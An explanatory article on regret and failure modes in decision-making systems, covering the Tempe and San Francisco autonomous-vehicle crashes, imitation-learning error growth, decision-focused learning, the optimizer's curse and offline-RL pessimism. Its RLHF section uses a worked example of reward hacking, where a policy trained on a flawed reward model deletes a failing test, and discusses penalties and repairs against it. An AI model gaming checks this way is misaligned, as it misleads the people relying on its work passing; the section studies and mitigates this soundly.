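Looking first also protects against moderately wrong beliefs, but a system that is very confident in a wrong belief has little reason to look. With a perfect camera, creeping is the best option whenever the chance of a pedestrian is between about 0.5% and 83%. A vehicle that estimates 2% when the true chance is 10% now creeps, just as it would if it knew the truth, and its suboptimality gap drops from 7 to 0. For a vehicle that estimates 0.1%, the calculated benefit of looking is less than the 0.5 lost by creeping, so it proceeds. When the true chance is 10%, it loses 10 per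 approach instead of 0.8.

### Planning for the most likely case

Some planners take the single most likely state and act as if it were certain. At the crossing, the most likely state is an empty road, where proceeding causes no loss. All of the expected loss from proceeding comes from the 2% case, which these planners ignore.

Such a planner can have high regret even when its beliefs are accurate. If it correctly estimates a 10% chance of a pedestrian, it still proceeds, and on average loses 7 more per approach than it would by slowing. It proceeds until a pedestrian is more likely than not, so at 49% it accepts an expected loss of 49 to avoid a loss of 3. It also never creeps forward to check for a pedestrian, because it assumes the road is empty.

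Engineers have good reasons to make a system plan for a single best estimate of its surroundings. Twenty nearby road users with three plausible moves each could combine in about 3.5 billion ways, and a car has a fraction of a second to decide. This approach usually works well when errors in either direction are about equally harmful, as in small corrections within a lane. It fails badly when one unlikely state is far more dangerous than the others. Including a few such states in the plan, chosen for their potential harm as well as their likelihood, would avoid the worst failures.

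### Confidence outside the training data

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, when a calibrated system gives a 2% chance that a pedestrian is at a crossing, there is one about 2% of the time. Distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it encounters in use, can make a calibrated system miscalibrated even if its software hasn't changed.

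In the earlier mix of nine quiet crossings to one busy one, the chance of a pedestrian averages 2%. A system that can't tell quiet crossings from busy ones and estimates 2% everywhere is perfectly calibrated over the whole city. If the operator moves it to a district where every crossing is busy, the true chance is 11% but the system still estimates 2%, so it proceeds and loses 8 more per approach than it would by slowing. Another calibration check on the old streets would not reveal the problem.

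Learned classifiers can also become more confident as inputs become less like their training data. A simple classifier gives each image a score x and converts it to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Suppose the training images all scored between −2 and 2, where the formula fitted well. A score of 2 gives 88%. If glare on a wet road then produces a score of 8, the formula gives 99.97%, because it extends the same curve far beyond the training scores. A classifier that must divide 100% among a fixed list of labels also cannot indicate that an object belongs to none of them.

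### Prediction errors that build up

A planner that looks several seconds ahead needs to predict what other road users will do at each step, and one wrong prediction shifts the starting point for the next. Wang, Fang and Zhang (2025), in *Heterogeneous Decision Making in Mixed Traffic*, work this out for an automated car interacting with one human driver. In their simplest case, the state at each step is a linear function of the previous state and both vehicles' actions. The deviation e of the predicted state from the real one starts at zero and changes from step l to the next by the rule

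$$e_{l+1} = A\,e_l + B\,\epsilon_l$$

Here ε is the error in predicting the driver's action, B is the effect of that action on the state, and A describes how a deviation carries over from one step to the next. Suppose each prediction adds a 10 cm error in the same direction. After ten steps, the predicted position is off by 1 m if deviations carry over unchanged, about 20 cm if they halve at each step, and 2.6 m if they grow by 20% a step.

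Wang and colleagues use this to derive an upper limit on the car's regret relative to the best policy for the human driver's actual behavior. As the car plans further ahead, the part of the limit due to errors in estimating what lies beyond the planning horizon shrinks, while the part due to prediction errors within the horizon grows. Planning further ahead therefore lowers the limit only up to a point, then raises it. They assume that the car knows exactly how both vehicles respond to their controls, so a real car would have further errors to account for.

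### When copying an expert leads off course

Many robots and vehicles learn by imitation. In the simplest method, behaviour cloning, a program trains on recordings of an expert and learns to predict the expert's action from what the expert observed. The recordings mostly show situations that experts get into. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of steering back from the edge. If the learned policy makes a small error and the car drifts towards the edge, the policy's own actions have caused a distribution shift. It now faces situations that were rare in its training data, so it is more likely to err again.

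The classic analysis bounds the damage. Take a task of H steps in which each step pays between 0 and 1, and let ε be the average rate at which the policy departs from the expert's action in states the expert visits. Until the first departure, the policy is still on the expert's path, so the chance of a first departure at any given step is no higher than the error rate at that step. After it, the policy could lose everything in the remaining steps, of which there are at most H. Adding this up over H steps gives

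$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \le \epsilon H^2$$

where J is the expected total payoff, π* the expert and π̂ the learned policy. If errors are spread evenly over the steps, the limit is about half this. An error rate of 0.1% could then cost about 5 points out of 100 in a task of 100 steps, and about 20 out of 200 when the task is twice as long. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, credit Ross and Bagnell with showing in 2010 that growth with the square of H can really occur, even with only three states.

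The limit on regret for behavior cloning is pessimistic when mistakes are easy to repair. DAgger, a 2011 algorithm, lets the learner act during training and has the expert label the states the learner reaches, including the bad ones. Its guarantee depends on the most that a single wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If that amount is small and doesn't grow with the length of the task, regret grows only in proportion to the length, but if one wrong action can ruin the whole run, the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning.

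Foster and colleagues show that even plain cloning can avoid regret that grows with the square of the number of steps, H. They train with the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises a policy for giving a low probability to something the expert did, and they count errors per run instead of per step. If a candidate policy would depart from the expert in 5% of runs, the chance that none of 100 demonstrated runs would reveal this is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, however long the runs are. Regret is at most the fraction of runs with a departure multiplied by the maximum total reward in a run. For a given fraction, this limit grows in proportion to H if each step's reward can be up to 1, and does not grow with H if the maximum total is fixed.

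This result requires a deterministic expert, a set of candidate policies that includes the expert's, and the same rule at every step. If the system learns a separate rule for each step, demonstrations of step 5 provide no information about step 6, and regret again grows with the square of the run's length. This growth can also be unavoidable when the expert acts partly at random. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that regret did not rise with longer runs when total reward was kept on a fixed scale.

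Continuous actions can make a learner's errors much worse. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) point out that the favourable results require the learner to match the expert's actions in a very strict sense. That is possible with a short list of moves, but a policy that steers 3.02 degrees when the expert steered 3.00 has not matched exactly and may never do so. They prove that, for some systems, the ratio of errors in use to errors on the expert's data grows exponentially with the length of the task. As an illustration of exponential growth, a 1 mm deviation that grows by 10% a step reaches almost 14 m after 100 steps.

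A policy cloned from expert demonstrations can make errors that grow with time even in a stable system, where disturbances die out if left alone. The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert, and the demonstrations aren't enough to determine which one the policy is controlling. Applying no control would keep either system stable, but it would copy the expert badly. Any smooth, deterministic policy that copies the expert well on the demonstrations destabilises one of the two. In a simulation of a system built to be hard in this way, a cloned policy's errors grew with time. Applying no control did worse than the learned policies at first, but eventually did better than all of them.

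The proof covers any method that learns only from expert data and produces a smooth policy that is deterministic or adds the same kind of noise in every state. It does not cover some popular robot policies. Diffusion policies generate actions by gradually refining random noise, and action chunking commits to several actions at a time without checking the state in between. Both reduced the growth of errors in the simulation. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states also prevent this growth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies chunking and wider data collection as remedies. However, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system itself is unstable, no method can avoid exponential error growth from demonstrations alone in the worst case.

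These results do not contradict the experiment with the walking robot, because the proof shows only that some systems are hard. An engineer who knows only the error rate on the expert's recordings can't tell whether their system is one of them, so a low error rate there is weak evidence of low regret in use.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's automated-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph. The software tracked her until the crash.

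| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
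| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the software repeatedly treated a woman who was steadily crossing the road as a new, stationary object. When a label lasted long enough to build up a history of positions, the software assigned the object a typical goal for that label, which for a vehicle or bicycle was to follow its lane. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

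The car still had time to stop 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was about 243 feet (74 m) from the point of collision. The software limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and let it increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second. A rough calculation from these limits and the recorded speeds gives a stopping distance of about 42 m, ignoring delays in the brakes, so the car could have stopped within these limits if it had started braking at least a little over two seconds before impact. During that time the software had detected an object but did not predict that it would enter the lane.

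The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but another design choice delayed braking. To avoid violent reactions to false alarms, Uber had programmed the car to hold back braking for one second while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. The operator got no alert at the start of this delay. By the end of it, the car could no longer avoid a collision within the limits, and it was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. At 0.2 seconds before impact, the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. It was travelling at 39 mph when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

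The lost second probably mattered less than the lost tracking history. By the same rough calculation, braking immediately at 1.2 seconds would have cut the impact speed only to the low or mid thirties, because the limits let deceleration build up only slowly. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, it would have been in the low twenties. The lower speed could well have changed her injuries, but a correct prediction two seconds earlier could have avoided the collision.

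Two simulations suggest that better alternatives were available, though neither isolates a single fault. Uber reran the crash with software from September 2018, which labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted her crossing and stopped in time. Volvo simulated its factory-fitted emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The braking system avoided a collision in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. This simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking straight at constant speed.

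The NTSB identified the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because she had been looking at her phone. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment procedures and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. The design relied on the operator to catch the software's errors but gave her almost no warning.

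### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped briefly, and then drove about 20 feet with her underneath. Cruise (2024) released a redacted root-cause analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired. The analysis relied on Cruise's data.

The car's two movements need to be assessed separately. The Nissan struck the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. She landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before contact, which was the last moment when a brake command could have prevented it. The Cruise car began to brake 0.25 seconds before contact and slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, so the first impact carries little regret when the car is compared with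 such a driver.

The car's software had predicted separate paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian and checked whether either would cross the car's path, but not whether the two would collide. About two seconds passed between the Nissan's impact with the pedestrian and the last moment for braking. A system that reacted faster and treated a collision in the next lane as a reason to brake might have braked in that time, although Exponent concluded that even then it might not have avoided contact.

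Just before contact, the car's body hid most of the pedestrian from the lidar sensors, which use laser light to locate objects. Only her raised leg was in view, and the software tracked her position incorrectly. The car detected a collision but classified it as a side impact instead of a frontal one. This led to the second movement, because the car was programmed to pull over to the edge of the outermost lane after a side impact of this kind. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop.

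The car stopped 1.78 seconds after contact. It was already in the outermost lane, which met the location requirement for pulling over, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane. The software concluded that the car still had to move, and within a tenth of a second the car set off again, reaching 7.7 mph. According to Exponent, the root cause of this movement was that the software mistook the collision for a side impact, and the map error was a contributing factor. On that account, the car would probably have stayed where it was if the system had avoided either error.

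Unlike in Tempe, the label did not affect what happened after the impact. The collision software treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a person, so intermittent recognition of the pedestrian did not change the response. The response depended on where the software placed her, and once it had placed her beside the car, moving out of traffic looked like the safer option.

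The car could have stayed still, and Exponent says an alert human driver would not have driven on without finding out what had happened. The crossing example used illustrative penalties of 3 for blocking a lane and 100 for driving over someone. With those penalties, staying still is better whenever the chance that a person is underneath exceeds 3%. After an unexplained collision, when a person has just disappeared from the sensors' view, the estimated chance should be far higher than that. Cruise redacted the details of how the software rated a collision, so outsiders can't tell whether the software gave any weight to a frontal impact.

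More evidence arrived while the car was moving. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a left-side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but never tracked them. The traction control intervened 3.8 seconds after contact because her body was resisting the car's motion. If the software's belief state had included the possibility of a person under the car, these signals together would have greatly raised its estimated probability. The car began to stop at 5.8 seconds, but only because the software treated the left rear wheel's mismatch with the others as a vehicle malfunction. It came to rest three seconds later.

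## Why can an accurate model still lead to high-regret choices?

In Tempe and San Francisco, the software misjudged what was happening on the road. But a system can also make high-regret choices with a model that does well on ordinary accuracy tests. These tests average errors over many predictions, whereas an error causes regret only if it changes the choice. Because a system picks the option with the highest predicted value, it tends to pick options whose value the model overestimates.

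### Small errors that change the choice

Suppose a delivery robot can take route A, which takes 10 minutes, or route B, which takes 12. Two models predict the times as follows.

| | Route A | Route B | Mean squared error | Choice | Regret (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True times | 10 | 12 | | A | |
| First model | 11.5 | 11 | 1.6 | B | 2 |
| Second model | 15 | 17 | 25 | A | 0 |

The first model has about a fifteenth of the second model's squared error, yet it leads to the slower route. The choice depends only on the predicted difference between the routes. The second model is 5 minutes too high on both routes, so it gets the difference right. The first is only a quarter of a minute too high on average, but its predicted difference is off by 2.5 minutes, which is enough to make the slower route look faster.

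*Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) bases a training method on this observation. The method starts with the adjustment that would reduce squared error and removes the components that don't affect the decision. The paper also notes that a perfect prediction would always give the best route, so accuracy and decision quality don't inherently conflict. They conflict when a model is too simple, or has too little data, to get everything right.

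The same reasoning applies to gathering data. In the tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning*, Liu (2026) argues that collecting data wherever predictions are most uncertain is poorly suited to improving decisions. If the robot also had a route C that takes between 30 and 50 minutes, timing it would remove the most uncertainty but could not change which route the robot should choose.

### Training on regret

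Decision-focused learning trains a prediction model to reduce the regret of the choices that follow from its predictions. Let w be the true travel times in a past case, ŵ the model's prediction of them, x*(w) the best choice for times w, and F the total time or cost of a choice. Training then looks for model settings θ that minimise the average hindsight regret over N past cases:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[F\big(x^*(\hat w_\theta^{(i)});\,w^{(i)}\big) - F\big(x^*(w^{(i)});\,w^{(i)}\big)\Big]$$

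Minimising regret is harder than minimising squared error because regret changes in jumps. If the first model's prediction for route A fell from 11.5 to 11.4 minutes, the robot would still take B and the regret would still be 2. The regret drops to 0 only when the prediction for A falls below 11. Most training methods make small adjustments in whichever direction improves the result, but here a small adjustment leaves the regret unchanged.

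One solution is to train on a smoother substitute for regret, such as SPO+ (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2022). If route A is actually faster by g minutes and the model predicts ĝ, the SPO+ loss is max(0, g − 2ĝ). The first model's loss is 2 − 2 × (−0.5) = 3. It falls steadily as the predicted advantage of A grows, reaching zero when that advantage is 1 minute. The second model's loss is already zero.

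Zheng, de Nijs and Lam (2026), in *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning via Neural Optimization Layers for Edge Selection*, applied the idea to a much larger routing problem. A vehicle must visit every stop once and return to the start, and the cost of travelling between two stops depends on the direction. They first trained a neural network to turn a table of costs into a soft tour, in which each link between stops has a weight from 0 to 1. They then froze this network and trained the cost predictor through it. The predicted costs determine the soft tour, and the training loss is the cost of that tour at the true, recorded costs. The weights change smoothly with the predictions, so small changes in the predictions now affect the loss.

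The hardest of the main tests had 200 stops. Regret is a tour's extra cost as a percentage of the best tour's cost, so 178% means the tour cost nearly three times as much as the best one.

| Training method | Mean regret | 95th percentile of regret | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 178% | 252% | 1.4 seconds |
| SPO+ | 26% | 53% | 13 hours |
| PFYL, which learns from optimal tours and randomly altered costs | 16% | 25% | 11 hours |
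| Zheng and colleagues, fast tour builder | 21% | 37% | 94 seconds |
| Zheng and colleagues, exact solver | 14% | 26% | 94 seconds |

The gain over squared error is large, but the test favoured decision-focused training. Zheng and colleagues generated artificial data in which the costs had a curved relationship to the available information, and every method had to use a straight-line model, which could not fit that curve. With plenty of data and a predictor flexible enough to learn the true average costs, training on squared error would also lead to good tours. They trained with only one random seed, so the results don't show how much regret varies between training runs. In smaller tests with 100 stops, their method did noticeably worse when the relationship was more curved, and all the methods had high regret when the predictor saw only two of the ten relevant features.

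A model with low average regret can also make a few very bad choices. On the 200-stop problem, the fast tour builder's worst tour had a regret of 82%, about four times the builder's mean regret. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) therefore trains on the CVaR of regret (the mean over the worst cases) instead of the overall average. This differs from training on the CVaR of travel times, because a slow trip has no regret if every other route was at least as slow.

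In another test, a vehicle had a travel budget and collected rewards at the stops it reached. The fast route builder had lower mean regret than the exact solver in 11 of 12 settings, even though both used the same predictions. With the tours, the exact solver did better every time. One likely reason for the difference is that a route that looks best under a tight budget often includes legs that use more of the budget than the model predicted, so the vehicle runs out before reaching the later stops.

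### The option that looks best is usually overrated

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes a general version of this problem. Suppose three options are all truly worth 0, and the estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85 because the option with the highest error ranks first. A decision-maker who takes that estimate at face value will therefore get 0.85 less than expected, on average.

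The expected disappointment grows with the number of options. It is about 1.54 for ten options and, according to *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, about 2 for thirty. A more thorough search therefore makes the winning estimate less trustworthy.

Disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ more, because the option with the highest estimate is then more often the best one. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give these figures for three options with evenly spaced true values.

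| Gap between neighbouring true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper understated the problem because of a simulation error. For a gap of 1, it reported a disappointment of 0.22 instead of the correct 0.54.

An inflated estimate causes regret only when it leads the decision-maker to pass over a better option. When all three options are worth 0, the decision-maker may be disappointed but has no regret, because no other choice would have been better. Suppose instead that a robot has a proven policy worth 0.5 and considers replacing it with an untested one that is really worth 0. If the estimation error again has a standard deviation of 1, the robot will wrongly switch 31% of the time. If it considers ten such policies and takes the one with the highest estimate,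 it will wrongly switch 97.5% of the time, and its expected regret will rise from 0.15 to 0.49.

Regret also arises when some estimates are noisier than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal explains that an option may rank first because its estimate is more uncertain. An untried manoeuvre with a noisy estimate is more likely to look excellent than a familiar one with a precise estimate.

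Overestimates can add up over a sequence of decisions. Many planning programs work backwards, valuing each situation by the highest estimate among the available actions. If each step has ten equally good actions and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, taking the highest estimate adds an average of 1.54 per step, so a five-step plan looks about 7.7 better than it is.

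### The Bayesian correction

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate before comparing them. If the true values of such options typically average μ with variance τ², and option i has an estimate x_i whose error has variance σ_i², the adjusted estimate is

$$\hat v_i = \frac{\tau^2 x_i + \sigma_i^2\,\mu}{\tau^2+\sigma_i^2}$$

This formula assumes that values and errors both follow normal distributions. It pulls every estimate towards the typical value, and pulls noisy ones furthest. Suppose μ is 0 and τ is 1. A familiar manoeuvre has an estimate of 1.5 with an error standard deviation of 0.5, and an untried one has an estimate of 2.5 with an error standard deviation of 2. The adjusted values are 1.2 and 0.5, so the familiar manoeuvre is the better choice. If the assumptions are correct, each adjusted value is the option's expected value given all the estimates, so picking the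 highest causes no disappointment on average.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that this guarantee no longer holds when the prior, the assumed distribution of true values, is wrong. A wrong noise level has a similar effect. If the engineers believe that the error for the untried manoeuvre has a standard deviation of 1 instead of 2, the manoeuvre's adjusted value becomes 1.25 and it ranks highest again.

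Engineers can sometimes infer the prior from the options' own estimates. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler use this kind of hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as does a similar paper published a year later. In the example of the ten untested policies, the estimates would vary about as much as expected from error alone. This suggests that the policies hardly differ, so the correction pulls all ten estimates close to 0 and the robot keeps its proven policy.

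But the method needs a group of comparable options, and an unprecedented manoeuvre may not belong to one. It also can't detect an error that all the estimates share. If a simulator overrates every new policy by 1, the estimates are still consistent with one another, and the system still passes over the proven policy.

### When the reward itself is learned

So far it has been clear what counts as a good result, even when the size of the payoff was uncertain. In many systems, a program has to learn what counts as good. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy that earns the most reward. When nobody can write the reward down, engineers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is common for language models. They ask people to compare pairs of outputs and train a reward model to predict their preferences.

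A reward model that is accurate on its training data may be badly wrong about the outputs of a policy trained against it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that optimising the policy shifts the distribution of outputs, so accurate predictions under the old distribution don't guarantee accurate predictions under the new one.

| Action | Share of training data | True payoff | Learned reward |
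|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the fault | 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Apply a partial patch | 89.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Delete the test that fails | 0.1% | 0 | 1 |

The reward model's average error is only 0.001, and it would be about the same on fresh data of the same kind. But a policy optimised against the model always deletes the test, with a regret of 0.9. If test deletion were ten times rarer in the data, the average error would be ten times smaller, but the regret would be the same.

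For a single decision, a short calculation relates the two quantities. Let u be the true payoff, r̂ the learned reward and ε the average size of the difference between them on the training data. J(π) is the expected true payoff of policy π, π* is the best policy and π̂ is the policy that scores highest on the learned reward. By that reward π̂ is at least as good as π*, so it can be truly worse only if the model overrates π̂ or underrates π*:

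$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}|\hat r-u| + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}|\hat r-u| \;\le\; (C_{\pi^*}+C_{\hat\pi})\,\epsilon$$

C_π is the largest ratio between how often π takes an action and how often that action appears in the data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) also uses the second step, which is a standard conversion. For the policy that always deletes the test, C_π is 1,000, so an average error of 0.001 allows a loss as large as the whole range of payoffs. If the data include every action, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. But when the rarest action makes up 0.1% of the data, guaranteeing regret of at most 0.1 requires an average error of at most 0.00005.

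More data on rare actions would not solve every problem with learned rewards. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which the comparisons connect every state and the training loss is as low as possible, yet the learned reward is badly misleading. This happens because the people making the comparisons judge a state partly by what it leads to. With numbers chosen for convenience, the example could be a machine that waits for a job (payoff 0, with a 50% chance per step that one arrives), sets up its tools (payoff −1), finishes the job (payoff 5) and waits again. The full cycle takes four steps on average and earns 4, or 1 per step.

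Setting up is valuable only because finishing comes next. Counting later rewards, setting up is worth 2 more than waiting, and finishing is worth 4 more than waiting. A reward model that learns these figures as rewards gives 2 for every setup step, compared with an average of 1.5 per step for the full cycle. The best policy under the learned reward is therefore to set up forever, which actually earns −1 per step.

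A reward model's accuracy does not determine how quickly a policy trained on it improves. Accuracy usually measures how often the model ranks two outputs correctly and ignores how far apart it scores them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, for almost any two accuracy levels, training with a reward model at one level can increase the true reward much more slowly than training with a reward model at the other. This happens when the slower model gives nearly equal scores to the outputs that the initial policy is likely to produce, because such small differences change the policy slowly.

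### Penalties for straying from a reference policy

A common safeguard in RLHF is to penalise the new policy for departing from a reference policy, usually the one that training started from. The program maximises the expected learned reward minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The best policy for this combined objective is

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\hat r(a)/\lambda}$$

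If the reference policy takes the three repair actions as often as they appear in the training data, the result depends heavily on λ.

| Strength of the penalty, λ | How often the agent deletes the test | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 100% | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 60% | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.34 |
| The reference policy itself | 0.1% | 0.36 |

A well-chosen penalty removes most of the regret. If the penalty is too weak, the agent can still exploit the error, but too strong a penalty prevents nearly all the improvement the reward model could have provided. The right strength depends on how wrong the model is about rare actions, which the engineers don't know. If the learned reward for deleting the test were 2 instead of 1, a penalty of 0.1 would no longer help, and the agent would delete the test 99.8% of the time.

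The penalty also depends on how far the probabilities move, regardless of how much harm an action does. Suppose deleting the test has a true payoff of −100 because it lets a dangerous fault through. With λ at 0.1, the agent still deletes the test only 2.3% of the time, but this small departure from the reference policy lowers the average payoff from 0.4 to about −1.5.

Another approach is to correct the reward model where the new policy exploits it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares behaviour from the reference policy with behaviour from the policy that is best under the current reward, and uses people's preferences between them to repair the reward. Under certain conditions, total regret over T rounds grows only with the square root of T, so a hundred times as many rounds would cut the average regret per round to about a tenth. The conditions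 include that the true return is a linear function of known features of the behaviour, and that the two policies differ in ways that are informative about the reward. Each round also requires samples of the flawed policy's behaviour, so someone has to run or simulate it.

### Choosing by a lower estimate

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy entirely from existing records, such as hospital charts or logs of human driving. The main defence against overrated actions here is pessimism, which means choosing actions based on a low estimate of their value instead of the central estimate.

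*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) begins with a single decision. Suppose each recorded payoff varies with a standard deviation of 1. Action A appears 100 times in the records with an average payoff of 1.0, and action B appears once with a payoff of 1.8, so their standard errors are 0.1 and 1. A system that chooses the action with the highest average picks B. If it first subtracts two standard errors from each average, the estimates fall to 0.8 for A and −0.2 for B, so it picks A.

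If every action's true value lies within its margin b of the estimate, regret is at most twice the margin of the best action, or 0.4 if the best action is A. The system picks the action with the highest lower estimate, so the chosen action is worth at least as much as the best action's lower estimate. That lower estimate is at most 2b below the best action's true value. Poor data on the other actions don't affect this bound, whereas the regret of a system that picks the highest average can depend on the largest error among all the actions.

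This requires no prior, unlike the Bayesian correction, but the margins must hold for all the actions at once. For 95% confidence that the margins for ten actions all hold, each must be about 2.8 standard errors, instead of the 2 needed for a single action.

For a sequence of H decisions, Jin and colleagues work backwards from the last one. At each step, the program estimates the value of every action from the records, subtracts a margin Γ, and chooses the action with the highest result. This lower value then serves as the value of the situation when the program considers the step before. With high probability, the policy's suboptimality gap is at most

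$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

The expectation is taken over the situations that the best policy π* would reach and the actions it would take, so only the margins there affect the bound. If rewards and transitions are linear in known features and the records cover the best policy well, the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded runs, so four times as many runs roughly halve it. The bound also grows with the square of the number of steps.

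### How much the records must cover

Jiang and Xie compare this with methods that optimise the central estimate. Both kinds of guarantee depend on the coverage ratio C_π, which in a sequential problem compares how often a policy visits a situation and takes a given action there with how often the same combination appears in the records. Without pessimism, the bound contains the largest ratio for any policy the program might consider. With pessimism, it contains only the ratio for the comparator:

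$$J(\pi_{\text{cp}}) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\pi_{\text{cp}}}\,\log(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here π_cp is the comparator, V_max is the largest possible total reward, γ is the discount factor and n is the number of recorded moves. |F| is the number of candidate value functions, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor".

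If a robot makes 20 two-way choices and every sequence leads somewhere different, there are about a million possible routes, and no set of records can cover them all with a ratio below a million. But if half the records come from one good driver, the ratio for that driver is at most 2. For the same precision, the pessimistic bound against that driver therefore needs about 500,000 times fewer records than a bound that requires covering every route.

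The guarantee can compare the learned policy with any policy that the records cover, so it is useful even when they don't cover the best policy. However, it then limits regret only relative to the covered policy. If no driver in the records ever slowed down near a school, low regret relative to those drivers doesn't show that the learned policy is cautious enough.

The theory also makes assumptions about how well the program can represent a policy's value. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents a method that keeps every value function consistent with the records and rates a policy by the lowest value any of them gives it. The paper notes that subtracting a separate margin for each action usually requires stronger assumptions. But the lowest value is difficult to find with neural networks. According to Jiang and Xie, practical versions update the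 values in a simpler way, so the theoretical guarantee no longer holds.

Pessimism can also help with learned rewards. Only about ten of 10,000 training examples would show the agent deleting a test, so a sensible margin for that action would be wide. Pessimism does not help with the machine that sets up forever, because the reward model there has enough data but has learned the wrong quantity.

### What too much pessimism costs

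The regret bound is proportional to the margins, so margins twice as wide as necessary double it. Overly wide margins can also change which action the system picks. Suppose action A has an average payoff of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1, and action B has an average of 1.2 with a standard error of 0.5. With a margin of one standard error, the lower estimates are 0.4 and 0.7, so the system picks B. With a margin of two standard errors, they are 0.3 and 0.2, so it picks A. If the averages are correct, picking A lowers the expected payoff by 0.7 each time.

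Choosing by the lower estimate is a form of maximin, applied only to the possibilities that the records haven't ruled out. More data narrow those possibilities, so the rule can avoid keeping the old treatment after a hundred successes with the new one. But like maximin, it does not minimise the largest possible regret. Jiang and Xie illustrate this with two actions whose plausible values have the same midpoint but different ranges. For example, one action might be worth between 0.4 and 0.6, and the other between 0 and 1. The rule picks the first because 0.4 is higher than 0. Yet each action could fall short of the other by as much as 0.6, and tossing a fair coin between them would halve the largest expected regret to 0.3.

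## Can a system keep regret low when some mistakes cannot be undone?

Choosing by a lower estimate suits a system that has to learn from a fixed set of records. A system that learns while operating can also collect its own data by trying actions and observing their rewards. Mathematicians have proved regret bounds, which are upper limits on total regret under stated assumptions, for many such learners. Nearly all of these proofs assume that the learner can recover from any single mistake.

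### What a regret bound promises

In the simplest setting, the multi-armed bandit, a learner picks one of K actions at each of T steps and receives a payoff between 0 and 1. Each action has a fixed average payoff, which the learner doesn't know. The comparator is given the averages but not the chance outcomes, so it always takes the action with the highest average.

A learner that settles early on whatever has paid best may settle on the wrong action, while one that keeps testing wastes steps on poor ones. The upper-confidence-bound algorithm (UCB1), which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published in 2002, balances the two:

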